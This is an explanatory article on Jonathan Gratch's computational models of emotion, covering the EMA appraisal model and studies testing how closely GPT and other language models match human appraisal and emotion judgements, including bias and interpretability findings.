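# Jonathan Gratch on large language models as models of emotion and appraisal

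## What is an appraisal model of emotion, and why did Gratch test GPT as one?

Jonathan Gratch is a computer scientist who has written programs that model human emotion for about twenty-five years, mostly based on appraisal theory. This is a family of psychological theories according to which emotions arise from how a person evaluates a situation against their own goals, rather than from the situation itself. Since 2023, he and his doctoral student Ala Tak have also studied large language models as models of emotion. These programs learn from vast amounts of human writing to continue a piece of text. Tak and Gratch began with OpenAI's GPT models, which were not designed around any theory of emotion but will readily describe what somebody in a story feels and why. They wanted to know how closely these answers follow the pattern that appraisal theory predicts for people.

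Gratch completed his doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1995, according to USC Dornsife's *Jonathan Gratch*, and made his career at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, where he directed research on virtual humans. He was the first editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, a journal on machines that recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. In *Twenty-Five Years of Research in Affective Computing* (2025), he calls the journal's founding his proudest contribution to the field's growth. On his own page, *Emotion and Virtual Human Research*, he announced a move to Vanderbilt University for autumn 2026. He has since moved, and Vanderbilt's *Computational Mind & Behavior* lists him as a professor in its College of Connected Computing.

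### One event, several emotions

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) includes one of the short stories the researchers gave to the model. In it, a pre-medical student studies hard for a quiz but does not know half the answers. Her section leader had forgotten to assign several of the readings and now refuses to raise her grade.

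Suppose a second student gets the same result on the same quiz, but is taking the course out of curiosity and doesn't plan to study medicine. The grade matters a great deal to the woman who wants to be a doctor, while her classmate barely reacts to it. Appraisal theorists describe the difference using appraisal variables: how much the event matters to the person, whether they want it, how much they expected it, who caused it, and whether they can do anything about it. A particular pattern of values of these variables goes with a particular emotion.

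Changing one value can change the emotion. The theory predicts anger if the student blames the section leader and thinks an appeal might succeed, but sadness if the grade is final and she can do nothing. Responsibility can also change the emotion. For example, the reading list might never have reached her study group, and everyone in it failed. She feels sad if a computer fault lost the email, but guilty if she had promised to forward it and forgot, though the grades are just as bad.

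### EMA

Gratch's best-known model came out of a training simulation for soldiers, the Mission Rehearsal Exercise. The simulated people in the exercise had to respond to whatever the trainee decided to do, so Gratch and his colleague Stacy Marsella couldn't script their emotions in advance. Instead, they built a program that works out which emotion makes sense as events unfold. They called it EMA, for "EMotion and Adaptation", and based it on the appraisal theory of the psychologists Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus.

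EMA, the program described in Marsella and Gratch (2009), starts from information that a human author writes by hand. This lists facts that can be true or false, actions with their preconditions and effects, and the value that the simulated person places on each fact. From it, EMA builds a picture of the person's situation, including past events, the present and possible futures, together with beliefs, intentions and probabilities. Perception and reasoning keep changing this picture. Appraisal is a separate process in which a set of simple tests runs over every item in the picture at once, and again whenever something changes. For each item that matters to the person, the tests return its desirability, likelihood and expectedness, who is responsible for it, whether the person could alter it (controllability) and whether something else might alter it (changeability).

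Rules then attach emotion labels to the results:

| Appraisal of an outcome | Label in EMA |
|---|---|
| Unexpected | Surprise |
| Wanted, not certain | Hope |
| Wanted, certain | Joy |
| Unwanted, not certain | Fear |
| Unwanted, certain | Sadness |
| Unwanted, someone else responsible, control not low | Anger |
| Unwanted for another person, oneself responsible | Guilt |

The patterns overlap, so one outcome can have two labels. The intensity of a threat depends on its likelihood multiplied by the value of what is at stake. EMA also maintains a running mood. For example, it sums the intensities of all current fears, maps the total to a number between zero and one, and adds that number to the intensity of each fear. The item with the highest adjusted intensity, among those the program has just used, determines what happens next.

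The next step is coping, which is whatever a person does about an emotional situation, either by changing the situation or by changing how they think and feel about it. When controllability is high, EMA favours planning and action. When controllability is low but circumstances may change by themselves, it favours putting things off. When controllability is low and circumstances are unlikely to change, the program changes the simulated mind instead. Wishful thinking lowers the probability that the simulated mind assigns to a bad outcome, distancing lowers the value of a threatened goal, and resignation drops the intention to reach that goal. The next appraisal uses these altered beliefs and goals, so it comes out differently, and the emotion may change even though nothing in the world has.

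Marsella and Gratch analyzed a case they had caught on video by accident. During a recording session, a pigeon flew in through the window at two actors. Within 2.6 seconds, the one holding an umbrella raised her eyebrows, backed away, lifted the umbrella as if to strike, lowered it, covered her mouth and came forward again, smiling and worried about the bird.

The simulation opens with a sound that no known action explains. Expectedness is low, the label is surprise, and the coping response is to seek information, so the simulated actor turns towards the noise. Two hundred milliseconds later, the simulation adds the approaching bird, which is also unexplained, and the label is again surprise. It then adds a possible future event, an attack by the bird that would injure her. The injury is unwanted and uncertain. Hitting the bird with the umbrella could prevent it, but the bird is too close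 for a swing, so controllability is low. The label is fear and the coping response is avoidance, so she runs.

As a side effect of running, she is far enough away after another 300 milliseconds to use the umbrella. The threat is the same, but she now has some control over it, so the label switches from fear to anger. Control also triggers planning. Hitting the bird requires a raised umbrella, which she can manage, and this creates hope. Then the pigeon gets tangled in the other actor's hair. The probability of an attack falls to zero, and her fear of injury disappears. She also doesn't want the bird to be hurt, and she can do something about it, so she abandons the umbrella and helps.

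The other actor showed much the same sequence of expressions, but she noticed the bird later, stood closer to it and had no umbrella. In EMA's terms, she lacked the option that turned fear into anger.

The model got one step wrong, labeling the response to the injured bird as anger when the video suggests concern. Marsella and Gratch attribute this to missing rules for emotions felt on another's behalf. They also set the simulation's delays themselves, partly from the video, and the idea that the bird might attack came from a hand-written rule. As they concede, the case illustrates how the model works but is weak evidence that people work the same way. Their claim that appraisal is always fast, and that slow emotions come from slow thinking, competes with theories that propose several levels of appraisal or a fixed order of checks. They admit that any model with several interacting processes,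 including theirs, can be adjusted to fit the timing of a single episode.

A language model is an interesting candidate partly because it doesn't need this information written by hand. Someone had to encode what an umbrella is for in EMA, while GPT takes the scene as a paragraph of English and needs no list of facts, actions and values. But GPT's workings are much harder to inspect. A researcher can read the controllability of an outcome directly from EMA's memory, but has to prompt GPT for a rating.

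### Testing a model step by step

In *Computational Models of Emotion*, Marsella, Gratch and Paolo Petta proposed breaking programs like EMA down into the steps they perform. Appraisal derivation turns a situation into appraisal ratings, for example that the refused grade is unwanted, somebody else's doing and hard to change. Affect derivation turns those ratings into an emotion, and intensity derivation sets how strong it is. Consequent derivation works out the emotion's effects on coping, belief and behaviour. Some of these effects act on the original cause and start the cycle again. A robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low acts on the cause directly, while one that only looks frightened relies on a person to see the display and plug it in.

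When broken into steps like this, programs that seem to have little in common often differ in only one or two. ALMA, a toolkit for creating animated characters, doesn't derive appraisals, so the author has to specify in advance how a character will appraise an attack. FLAME, which drives characters in interactive stories, and EMA both derive appraisals, but they calculate the intensity of hope and fear differently. FLAME adds the value of an outcome to its probability, while EMA multiplies them. Addition therefore produces strong fear of a dreadful outcome even when it has no chance of happening, whereas multiplication produces none. Comparing whole programs by their final labels could not have isolated this difference. Gratch and Marsella tested the competing formulas on people playing the board game Battleship, in an experiment that controlled who was winning and asked players how they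 felt during the game. Marsella and colleagues report that multiplication had the most support and fit hope and fear especially closely.

The same reasoning applies to GPT, which might answer "anger" to the quiz story because stories about refused grades tend to contain that word, yet rate the student as the cause of her own failure. Scoring only the emotion label would count this as a success. It would also miss a model that names the right emotion but then predicts a decision that angry people do not make. Asking separately about appraisals, emotions and consequences shows where a model's answers differ from people's.

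GPT's answers do not show how the model arrived at them. In EMA, the appraisal values produce the emotion label. In GPT, a low rating for control and the word "sadness" are answers to two questions, and a correlation between them does not establish that one led to the other. Joost Broekens argues in *Modeling the Experience of Emotion* (2009) that if programmers translate a theory faithfully into a model like EMA, the program's behaviour is a prediction of the theory, and a wrong prediction is a reason to revise the theory. Nobody translated appraisal theory into GPT, so a mismatch between its answers and people's is evidence against GPT as a model of people but not a reason to revise the theory.

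Some of the experiments describe emotions on three scales instead of by name: valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how activated the person is) and dominance (how much in control they feel). Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, and differ mainly in dominance. Valence corresponds loosely to the appraisal of whether an event suits the person's goals, and dominance to the appraisal of their ability to cope with it. But each appraisal is about a specific thing, and a person can hold several at once, whereas the scales summarize the person's overall state.

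None of these tests is evidence for or against a program having emotions. Broekens separates having an emotion from recognising, expressing or understanding one, and links having one to experience. Reisenzein and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, similarly distinguish an artificial agent's own emotion mechanism from a module that predicts others' emotions. The experiments with GPT test prediction. Even when discussing EMA, Gratch makes claims about function, saying that emotional mechanisms made artificial agents more adaptive. He says machine consciousness and emotional authenticity remain central issues in AI research but doesn't discuss them further.

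### What does appraisal theory describe?

EMA assumes that appraisal causes emotion, but not every psychologist agrees. James Russell proposed that when someone sees a bear walk out of the forest, their overall state changes sharply, they attribute the change to the bear, and only then do they work out what the bear means for their goals. On this account, people use appraisal to explain a feeling they already have, and the explanation may be wrong. Marsella and colleagues knew of no computational model that followed Russell's order. Even programs built on valence and arousal used appraisal to trigger emotion.

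Tak and Gratch frame the dispute as one over who does the appraising. Appraisal theory may describe the mechanism that produces emotions, or it may be a folk theory that observers use to explain what other people feel. Gratch's group has relied on the second reading in its work on reverse appraisal, which infers from someone's expression how they see the situation and what they want. Both readings may be right, since a folk theory can survive because it captures real regularities.

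The answer matters for a model trained on human text. If appraisal describes the mechanism that produces feelings, a model that has picked up the pattern has learned something about that mechanism, and it should be able to predict what a person feels given enough information about their goals. Tak and Gratch conclude that such models would suit emotion recognition. If appraisal is a folk theory, the model has learned how people account for emotions, so it should be good at predicting what an onlooker would say and should make the same mistakes. If both are right, the two kinds of prediction should agree for stock situations, such as an unfair grade, and differ where a person's history or goals are unusual. Tak and Gratch point out that the onlooker's view is enough for a storytelling program, while a therapy program has to identify what the client actually feels.

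Agreement between GPT and appraisal theory cannot show which of these answers is right, because all of them predict it. A more useful test is whether a model better matches first-person judgements, from people who lived through an event, or third-person judgements, from people who only read about it. This test is also imperfect, because people who describe their own past feelings rely on memory and may be explaining themselves with the same folk theory they apply to everyone else.

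## How closely do GPT models match people's judgements of emotion?

Tak and Gratch (2023), in *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?*, started with people's judgements of their own emotions. They took 35 stories in which people described emotional events from their lives, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the questions that the storytellers had answered about themselves. One storyteller had left for the United States a few months before their grandfather died, and had no family nearby when the news came. Tak and Gratch gave each story to each model once, in a separate conversation, and added almost no text to the original questions. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so the scores below date from 2023 and 2024.

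### Thirty-five remembered events

The questions covered seven appraisals, each rated from 1 to 9:

| Appraisal | What the person rated |
|---|---|
| Relevance | How important the event was to them |
| Congruence | How far it matched what they wanted |
| Self-accountability | How responsible they were for it |
| Other-accountability | How responsible someone else was |
| Future-expectancy | How far they expected things to turn out as they wished |
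| Problem-focused coping | How sure they were that they could influence the situation |
| Accommodative coping | How sure they were that they could deal with it emotionally |

*Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* reports that the models' appraisals and emotion labels closely matched people's without any prompt tuning. But GPT-4 had trouble with relevance. In their 2024 follow-up, Tak and Gratch point out that the storytellers were told to recall an emotional event, while the models had no information about how much the event had mattered. People also chose their own stories, and if nearly everyone picks something important, there is little variation in relevance for a model to predict.

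The storytellers named between one and eight emotions each, 2.3 on average, while the models always gave four. At least one of the model's words matched the storyteller's for 80% of the stories with GPT-3.5 and 77% with GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving four words makes a match more likely, and the first word alone matched for only 43% of the stories with GPT-3.5 and 37% with GPT-4. But the scoring was strict, since "fear" did not count as a match for "scared". It is hard to say whether 80% is good without a group of outside readers guessing the emotions in the same stories.

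Tak and Gratch also turned the emotion words into scores for valence, arousal and dominance. One method used word embeddings, which represent words as points in a space where related words lie close together. The researchers found a direction in this space that runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant words, and did the same for arousal and dominance. They then measured how far along each direction a word lay. The models' valence scores correlated with people's at 0.79 for GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for GPT-4. The correlations were 0.69 and 0.53 for arousal, and 0.34 and 0.03 for dominance. In the main results, which came from a dictionary of word scores, the correlation was weakest for arousal instead, so which dimension looks hardest appears to depend on the method.

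Tak and Gratch also compared which appraisals went with which emotions. In people's answers, valence (how good an event felt) went with congruence (whether they wanted the event), as appraisal theory predicts. In GPT-3.5's answers, valence went with future-expectancy (how well things were expected to turn out). Tak and Gratch attributed this to the ratings of congruence and future-expectancy being more strongly correlated in the model's answers than in people's. GPT-3.5 may therefore have failed to distinguish the two appraisals, rather than following an unusual rule about emotion. A student who has failed an exam but expects to pass the resit would rate them very differently.

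Results for the other two scales, arousal and dominance, were less clear. Arousal was weakly linked to relevance in people and to other-accountability in the models. Appraisal theory ties dominance to control, but neither model showed that link. People's dominance scores were linked to congruence instead, so the theory did not predict them well either.

Thirty-five stories is a small sample. A later study at USC's Institute for Creative Technologies, described in *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs*, used 5,636 accounts in three languages.

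### A coin-flip game

Remembered events differ in many ways at once. To change one thing at a time, Tak and Gratch asked the models to imagine a game in which two players take turns flipping a coin and the first to get four heads wins. The player had lost, was losing by two heads to none, was about to start, was winning by two heads to none, or had won. The stake was "a little bit", "a medium amount" or "a lot" of money. When the stakes were actual sums, from $1 to $1 million, the answers had been almost random. Each model produced 1,500 sets of ratings, covering how important and how likely winning was, how much control the player had over it, and five emotions.

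In *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009) measured how real players responded to the same five stages in a game of Battleship. An accomplice of the researchers watched each player's board through a hidden camera and rigged the hits and misses. Players put their chance of winning at 55% at the start, 27% when losing and 76% when winning. Among losing players, average fear was 25.6 out of 100 for those who most wanted to win and 3.6 for those who least did, as EMA predicts by multiplying likelihood and value. Fear vanished once the game was over. Joy and sadness grew more steeply as the outcome became certain. Players valued winning less as they lost, a coping response that EMA calls distancing, and more as they won.

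With the original wording, the models gave the wrong chance of winning for games that were already over. Some replies were evasive, with 50 as the answer or zeros throughout. GPT-3.5's hope depended on the state of play but hardly at all on the stake, whereas a real player's hope depends on both. GPT-4's fear did respond to the stake, but neither model reproduced the changes in how much people cared about winning. In GPT-4's answers, the importance of winning depended almost entirely on the amount of money, and little on whether the player was ahead or behind.

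Tak and Gratch then added a reminder to the prompts for won and lost games that the game was over, and in every case asked the model not to give a noncommittal answer such as 50. GPT-4's ratings of importance varied more with the state of play and came closer to people's. GPT-3.5's ratings went to the other extreme, varying almost entirely with the state of play and hardly at all with the stake. The researchers had added the reminders step by step, watching for the answers to shift, and then scored the models on the same game. The improvement shows that GPT-4 could give more humanlike answers, but not that it would do so in an unfamiliar situation without help.

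### The same game in another form

A further test used what Gratch calls the appraisal equivalence hypothesis, that two situations produce the same emotions if, and only if, people appraise them in the same way, however different they look. *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* (Gratch, Cheng and Marsella, 2015) tested this on people with two rigged games. Forty-nine people played Battleship and 78 played MouseWars, a computer game in which players spin roulette wheels to move a mouse towards their goal. All of them started level with their opponent, took the lead, then lost it and finished level.

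In both games, hope and joy rose and then fell back to levels that did not differ significantly from those at the start. That fits the hypothesis, although a sample of this size could miss a modest difference. But the players' appraisals had changed. In Battleship, their estimated chance of winning fell from 62 to 56, while the importance of winning rose from 59 to 75. Gratch and colleagues suggest that these two changes may have cancelled each other out.

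Tak and Gratch gave GPT-4 a Battleship version of the coin-flip questions, using the improved prompt. The table shows how much of the variation in its answers was due to the stake and how much was due to the state of play. Each share leaves out variation due to the other factor, so the two can add up to more than 100%.

| GPT-4's rating | Coin flip, original prompt | Coin flip, reworded | Battleship, reworded |
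|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Stake 75%, state 57% | Stake 69%, state 81% | Stake 21%, state 86% |
| Sadness | Stake 33%, state 89% | Stake 41%, state 92% | Stake 1%, state 85% |
| Importance of winning | Stake 99%, state 4% | Stake 86%, state 18% | Stake 56%, state 83% |

The state of play strongly affected GPT-4's emotion ratings in both games. The stake had a much smaller effect in Battleship than in the other game, and no detectable effect on sadness. If the two games are equivalent, the stake should have similar effects in both. But the Battleship prompt phrased the stakes and questions differently, and the researchers collected only about a tenth as many answers for it, so the game itself may not have caused the difference.

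They found a related problem when they varied how they gave GPT-4 the seven appraisal questions from the story study. Shuffling the questions did not reliably change any single rating. Asking them one at a time changed the ratings for other people's responsibility and both kinds of coping. GPT-4's rating of control depended partly on which other questions were in the conversation, unlike the stored value in EMA.

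Other groups ran similar tests in 2023. Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2023) gave OpenAI's models a clinical questionnaire on stress and coping, built from stories that develop over time. According to Tak and Gratch's summary, the models rated bad events as more negative than people did. Broekens, Hilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging From Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT could score text for valence, arousal and dominance without special training. It could also work out emotions from situations when the prompt contained an appraisal model to apply. Tak and Gratch's task was harder because their prompts did not explain how appraisals lead to emotions.

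### Two hundred written stories

In their 2024 study, Tak and Gratch turned to third-person judgements. They used 200 stories that Skerry and Saxe had written for research on how the brain represents other people's emotions. The story about the refused quiz grade is one of them. Each story describes a character in two or three sentences and was written to suggest one of 20 emotions without mentioning the character's reaction. People who sorted the stories picked the intended emotion 65% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

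GPT-4 rated the stories on the 38 appraisals that Skerry and Saxe's participants had used. Tak and Gratch then trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, to identify each story's intended emotion from the ratings. With ten of the appraisals, the classifier was right 94.5% of the time using GPT-4's ratings and 45.8% of the time using people's. With all 38, it was right 99.7% and 56.6% of the time, respectively.

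GPT-4's large lead in these percentages may come from near-identical ratings in the data. GPT-4 rated every story eight times, with a new name for the character each time and the randomness of its output set to zero, so the eight sets of ratings were probably almost identical. If some of them went into the training data and others into the test data, the classifier could succeed by recognising the story. Tak and Gratch do not describe how they divided the data. Each story also had several sets of human ratings, but these came from different people and would have been much less alike. Tak and Gratch acknowledge that GPT-4 is "essentially a single rater with some random noise". A fairer test would put all ratings of a story in either the training data or the test data, and would average the human ratings before comparing them with GPT-4's.

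The correlations are better evidence because they do not involve the classifier. Tak and Gratch averaged the ratings for each story and found that GPT-4's correlated with people's at 0.95 for pleasantness, 0.89 for whether the character had caused the event and 0.84 for risk. The lowest correlation was 0.53, for whether the event had already happened, and people seem to have disagreed with each other about that. Among the emotions, the correlation was 0.97 for happiness and 0.67 for surprise, with GPT-4 finding the stories more surprising than people did. Appraisals and emotions were also linked in similar ways. For example, risk strongly predicted fear in both sets of ratings.

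### Authors and readers

GPT-4 did better on these stories than on the remembered events, but the stories were also simpler and more stereotyped. To separate the effect of the story from that of the point of view, Tak and Gratch needed judgements of the same events from both the people who lived them and outside readers. They used crowd-enVENT, a collection of short descriptions by people who had rated their own events on 21 appraisals and named the emotion they felt. For 1,200 of the events, five readers had guessed the writer's answers.

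Tak and Gratch measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the average reader's than to the author's on 20 of the 21 appraisals. Averaged over all 21, the scores were:

| Comparison | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the average reader | 0.63 |
| The author and the average reader | 0.50 |
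| The author and GPT-4 | 0.46 |
| Individual readers with one another | 0.43 |

In *Affective Computing Group to Present 5 Papers in Glasgow* (Hill, 2024), Gratch says that "GPT reasons about emotions as if it's an 'average observer'". On this view, GPT is better at predicting what people think someone should feel than what that person actually feels.

However, averaging raises agreement by itself. Suppose each person's rating combines a judgement that everyone shares with a personal deviation, and the two vary equally. A program that always gave the shared judgement would correlate with any one person's ratings at 0.71, but with the average of five people at 0.91, because their deviations partly cancel. The program would appear to match the readers better than the authors, even though both groups judge events in the same way in this example.

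If the alpha scores behave like correlations, and readers agree with one another at 0.43, then averaging five readers should multiply GPT-4's agreement with a single reader by about 1.36. Dividing GPT-4's agreement with the readers' average, 0.63, by 1.36 gives 0.46, the same as its agreement with the author. Alpha is not quite a correlation, and pooling 21 appraisals is crude, but averaging seems to account for nearly all of the gap. The comparison of emotion labels has the same weakness, since it set the author's single label against the one most readers chose.

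GPT-4 also predicted the authors' appraisals nearly as well as the average reader did, and slightly better on six of them. Both predicted pleasantness well, but neither could predict how readily the author had accepted the consequences, where agreement was about 0.12. A sharper test of whether GPT-4 behaves like an "average observer" would use events that readers agree on but the author saw differently, and check whether GPT-4 makes the same mistake as the readers.

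Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, tested GPT-4 on the same 1,200 events, using the author's ratings as the standard. Their error measure is roughly the distance from the author's answer on the five-point scale, with large misses counting extra. A single run of GPT-4 had an error of 1.45, compared with 1.57 for a single reader, and GPT-4 was closer on all 21 appraisals. Voting reduced the error to 0.99 for five readers and 1.12 for five GPT-4 runs. The improvement for GPT-4 is surprisingly large, because repeated runs on a sample of the events differed from each other by only 0.61, leaving little variation for voting to correct. The comparison of one run with one reader is safer and suggests that GPT-4 was at least as good as an ordinary reader at working out what the author had thought.

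GPT-4's error rose from 1.12 to 1.22 when it named the emotion first. Ruder and colleagues had expected it to do better, since each emotion should have a typical pattern of appraisals. GPT-4 chose the author's emotion only about 55% of the time, but wrong labels explain little of the increase, because the error was almost as high when the label was right.

Longer descriptions also reduced errors for both readers and GPT-4, though the improvement began to level off at around 400 to 500 characters. About 800 of the 1,200 descriptions were no longer than 100 characters, too short to include much about the author's goals or history. Some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the authors may therefore come from what the authors left out.

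An observer's judgement may be enough for storytelling, but a therapy program that assumes the typical reaction could misjudge clients whose feelings are atypical. Tak and Gratch note that third-person ratings raise fewer privacy concerns than people's accounts of their own feelings. But they warn that relying on average judgements may hide real differences between people and repeat observers' prejudices.

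## Are the models' appraisals biased, and can they be steered?

An appraisal bias is a consistent tendency in one direction, such as rating most situations as less controllable than the people in them did. A model can have such a bias and still agree with the average reader. In *Aware Yet Biased*, Tak, Gratch and Scherer (2025) looked for appraisal biases in GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0. Klaus Scherer is one of the psychologists who developed appraisal theory. Tak described the findings in an essay for USC ICT but gave no scores, so the essay does not show how large the effects were.

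The first of two studies used the 5,636 accounts of emotional experiences in English, French and German. Both models predicted joy and anger well but did poorly on shame, fear and irritation. Most of their appraisals were close to what the writers had reported, and English prompts worked as well for the French and German accounts as for the English ones. But the models did little better than chance on control and power, the appraisals that separate anger from fear in EMA. These may be hard to infer from a text, since writers know what they could have done about a situation but often don't mention it.

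The second study used texts designed to bring out individual differences in appraisal, so that a model's ratings could be compared with those typical of a certain kind of person. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 both appraised situations like someone who is agreeable and emotionally competent, but has little power, is dissatisfied with life and doubts their ability to get things done (low self-efficacy).

Tak warns in the essay that a model with this profile could reinforce a vulnerable user's negative thinking. Someone who has lost a job and asks a chatbot what to do next might get an overly pessimistic picture of their chances. This prediction about users is based on the models' ratings.

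The low ratings and the near-chance accuracy may be separate problems. Suppose people rate their control over four events at 2, 4, 6 and 8. A model that answers 1, 3, 5 and 7 is biased, but adding one point to every answer would correct it. If a model answers 3 each time, it is also biased, and no fixed correction would show which events people could influence. The first study suggests that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 have at least some trouble distinguishing events people could influence from those they couldn't.

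Adding personality information to the prompts moved the models' appraisals somewhat towards the requested profile, but the effect was inconsistent and differed between the two models. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch found that the same personality prompt affected a model's language, behaviour and emotional tone differently in a negotiation, an ice-breaker, a group decision and a task that called for empathy.

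### Sharper categories in newer models

GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 are now old. The 2026 revision of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), from a group at Pennsylvania State University, covers eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers asked how much appraisals vary among situations that involve the same emotion. For instance, a forgotten birthday and a cruel remark can both cause guilt, but the two situations may differ in how much effort they take and how certain their outcomes are.

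The CoRE benchmark contains 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each prompt asked the reader to imagine being in a scenario and named the emotion they had felt in it. Seventy-two people in the United States each rated 30 scenarios on 17 appraisals, and the models answered the same questions.

The models arranged the emotions in broadly the same way as people, which supports Tak and Gratch's earlier results. But their ratings varied less within each emotion and differed more between emotions. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the ratings and scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. The emotions were most distinct in the newest models' ratings.

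GPT-4's ratings also had a large lead in Tak and Gratch's 2024 classifier test, possibly because the data contained near-identical ratings. CoRE counted each scenario once and still found a large gap, so GPT-4's advantage in 2024 was probably at least partly real. People's ratings are noisier, which also blurs the categories, but the Pennsylvania researchers report that their results held up when they controlled for this. A large advantage isn't necessarily good, since a model that treats all guilt alike may miss what is particular about a user's situation.

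Models from different companies also agreed with one another more closely than random groups of people did. This is consistent with the similar profiles of GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and suggests that a user who asks a second chatbot may not get a very different view.

Prompts did little to change this pattern. Giving the models a nationality barely changed how sharp their categories were. Giving them a personality made the categories less sharp, but the personalities with the largest effect also made the ratings less like people's and less consistent with appraisal theory. This supports Tak's caution about personality prompts.

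In the essay, Tak asks whether appraisal biases come from the original training text or from later training. *Too Categorical to be Human* answers this for sharp categories in one family of open models, OLMo 3 7B. Ratings within an emotion were already too uniform after the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. The differences between emotions grew most in the next stage, which used more text involving reasoning. The final stages, which shape how a model responds to users, made little difference. The low-power profile could still have another origin.

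### Where the emotion label forms

Tak's essay suggests that changing a model's internal representations might correct biases more reliably than prompts do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tried changing these representations in open models, whose internal values researchers can read and edit. They studied ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

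A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the ten models, uses 2,048 numbers per token and updates them in 16 layers. In each layer, an attention unit brings in information from other tokens and a feed-forward unit processes the result. The researchers focused on the last token because the model predicts the next word from its hidden state.

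They gave the models event descriptions from crowd-enVENT, the collection Tak and Gratch had used in 2024, and asked them to choose one of 13 labels. The models chose the writer's label roughly 40% of the time or more. Human readers do so about 50% of the time, and chance is about 7%.

To find where the emotion appears, the researchers used linear probes, which multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results. If a probe can identify the emotion in descriptions it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains that information in a simple form. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes improved until about layer 10 and then levelled off. Probes on the other nine models also levelled off around the middle layers. A more flexible probe did better than the linear one in the early layers, so those layers contain some of the information in a more complicated form.

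A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers used activation patching to check. They ran a model on two descriptions, for example one it labelled as guilt and one it labelled as sadness. They copied internal values from the first run into the second at chosen layers and let the second run continue. If the answer changed from sadness to guilt, the copied values were enough to change the model's choice.

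Copying the output of the attention units worked only in a band of middle layers, layers 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B. Replacing that output with zeros or random values did the most damage around layer 10 and had little effect in later layers. Layer 9 was the first where attention from the last token focused on emotionally important words in the description. When the researchers, as a check, asked for the first word of the description instead of the emotion, the final layers mattered most, so the middle band does not handle every question.

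The comparison of all ten models located the band only roughly because it copied five neighbouring layers at a time, nearly a third of the layers in Llama 3.2 1B. Narrower patches in that model still pointed to layer 10. Later research, reviewed in *Too Categorical to be Human*, found that the location also varies with the emotion.

A more important limit is that Tak and colleagues analysed only descriptions where the model and the writer had chosen the same label, at least 2,700 for each model. They wanted cases in which the model could do the task, but this leaves out the disagreements, where an appraisal bias would be easiest to see.

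### Changing one appraisal

The researchers then trained a separate probe for each appraisal. One of these was other-agency, which is how far someone else was responsible for the event. The probe's weights define a direction, and moving the hidden state in that direction raises the probe's estimate of other-agency. The directions for different appraisals overlap, so the same move might also change the estimate of pleasantness. To avoid this, the researchers removed the part of the direction that it shared with the other appraisals. They called the remainder z and changed the hidden state x as follows:

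x ← x + βz/‖z‖

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z, so dividing by it gives a vector of length one, and β sets the size of the step. A positive β raises the appraisal and a negative β lowers it.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the direction for pleasantness is (1, 0) and the direction for other-agency is (−3, 4). Removing the part of the other-agency direction that lies along the pleasantness direction leaves z = (0, 4), which has a length of 4. With β = 2, the formula adds (0, 2) to the hidden state. The estimate of other-agency rises by (−3 × 0) + (4 × 2) = 8, and the estimate of pleasantness stays the same. Appraisals that the researchers did not include can still change.

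At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, raising other-agency made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it produced more "guilt". Appraisal theory predicts the same for people. The researchers also changed two appraisals at once:

| Pleasantness | Other-agency | Labels that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Raised | Anger |
| Unchanged | Lowered | Guilt |
| Raised | Unchanged | Joy and pride |
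| Lowered | Unchanged | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, with no joy left |
| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, with no anger left |

According to the paper's appendix, pride replaced joy when other-agency went down. The main text can be read as saying that pride comes from raising both appraisals, but the appendix's version makes more sense because people are usually proud of things they did themselves.

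The same changes had little effect in late layers and odd effects in early ones, where raising pleasantness reduced joy and pride. The detailed steering results all come from Llama 3.2 1B, although the probing and patching covered all ten models.

Tak and colleagues leave open whether appraisals cause the emotion label inside the model. The two may only be correlated, or the influence may run from emotion to appraisal. The probes learned other-agency from descriptions in which people who blamed someone else were often angry. The direction for other-agency may therefore partly encode anger, and adding it could produce the word "anger" even if the model does not derive emotion from appraisal. Repeating the experiment with the emotion directions also removed from z would be a stronger test.

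Steering also doesn't show that a model relies on the appraisal when it isn't being steered. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) tested how language models infer a person's emotions from the outcome of an event and from appraisals of fairness and accountability. The models relied mainly on the outcome and fairness, and very little on accountability. Accountability is close to other-agency, the appraisal that changed guilt to anger in Llama 3.2 1B. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a direction that can change a model's answer may matter little in ordinary use.

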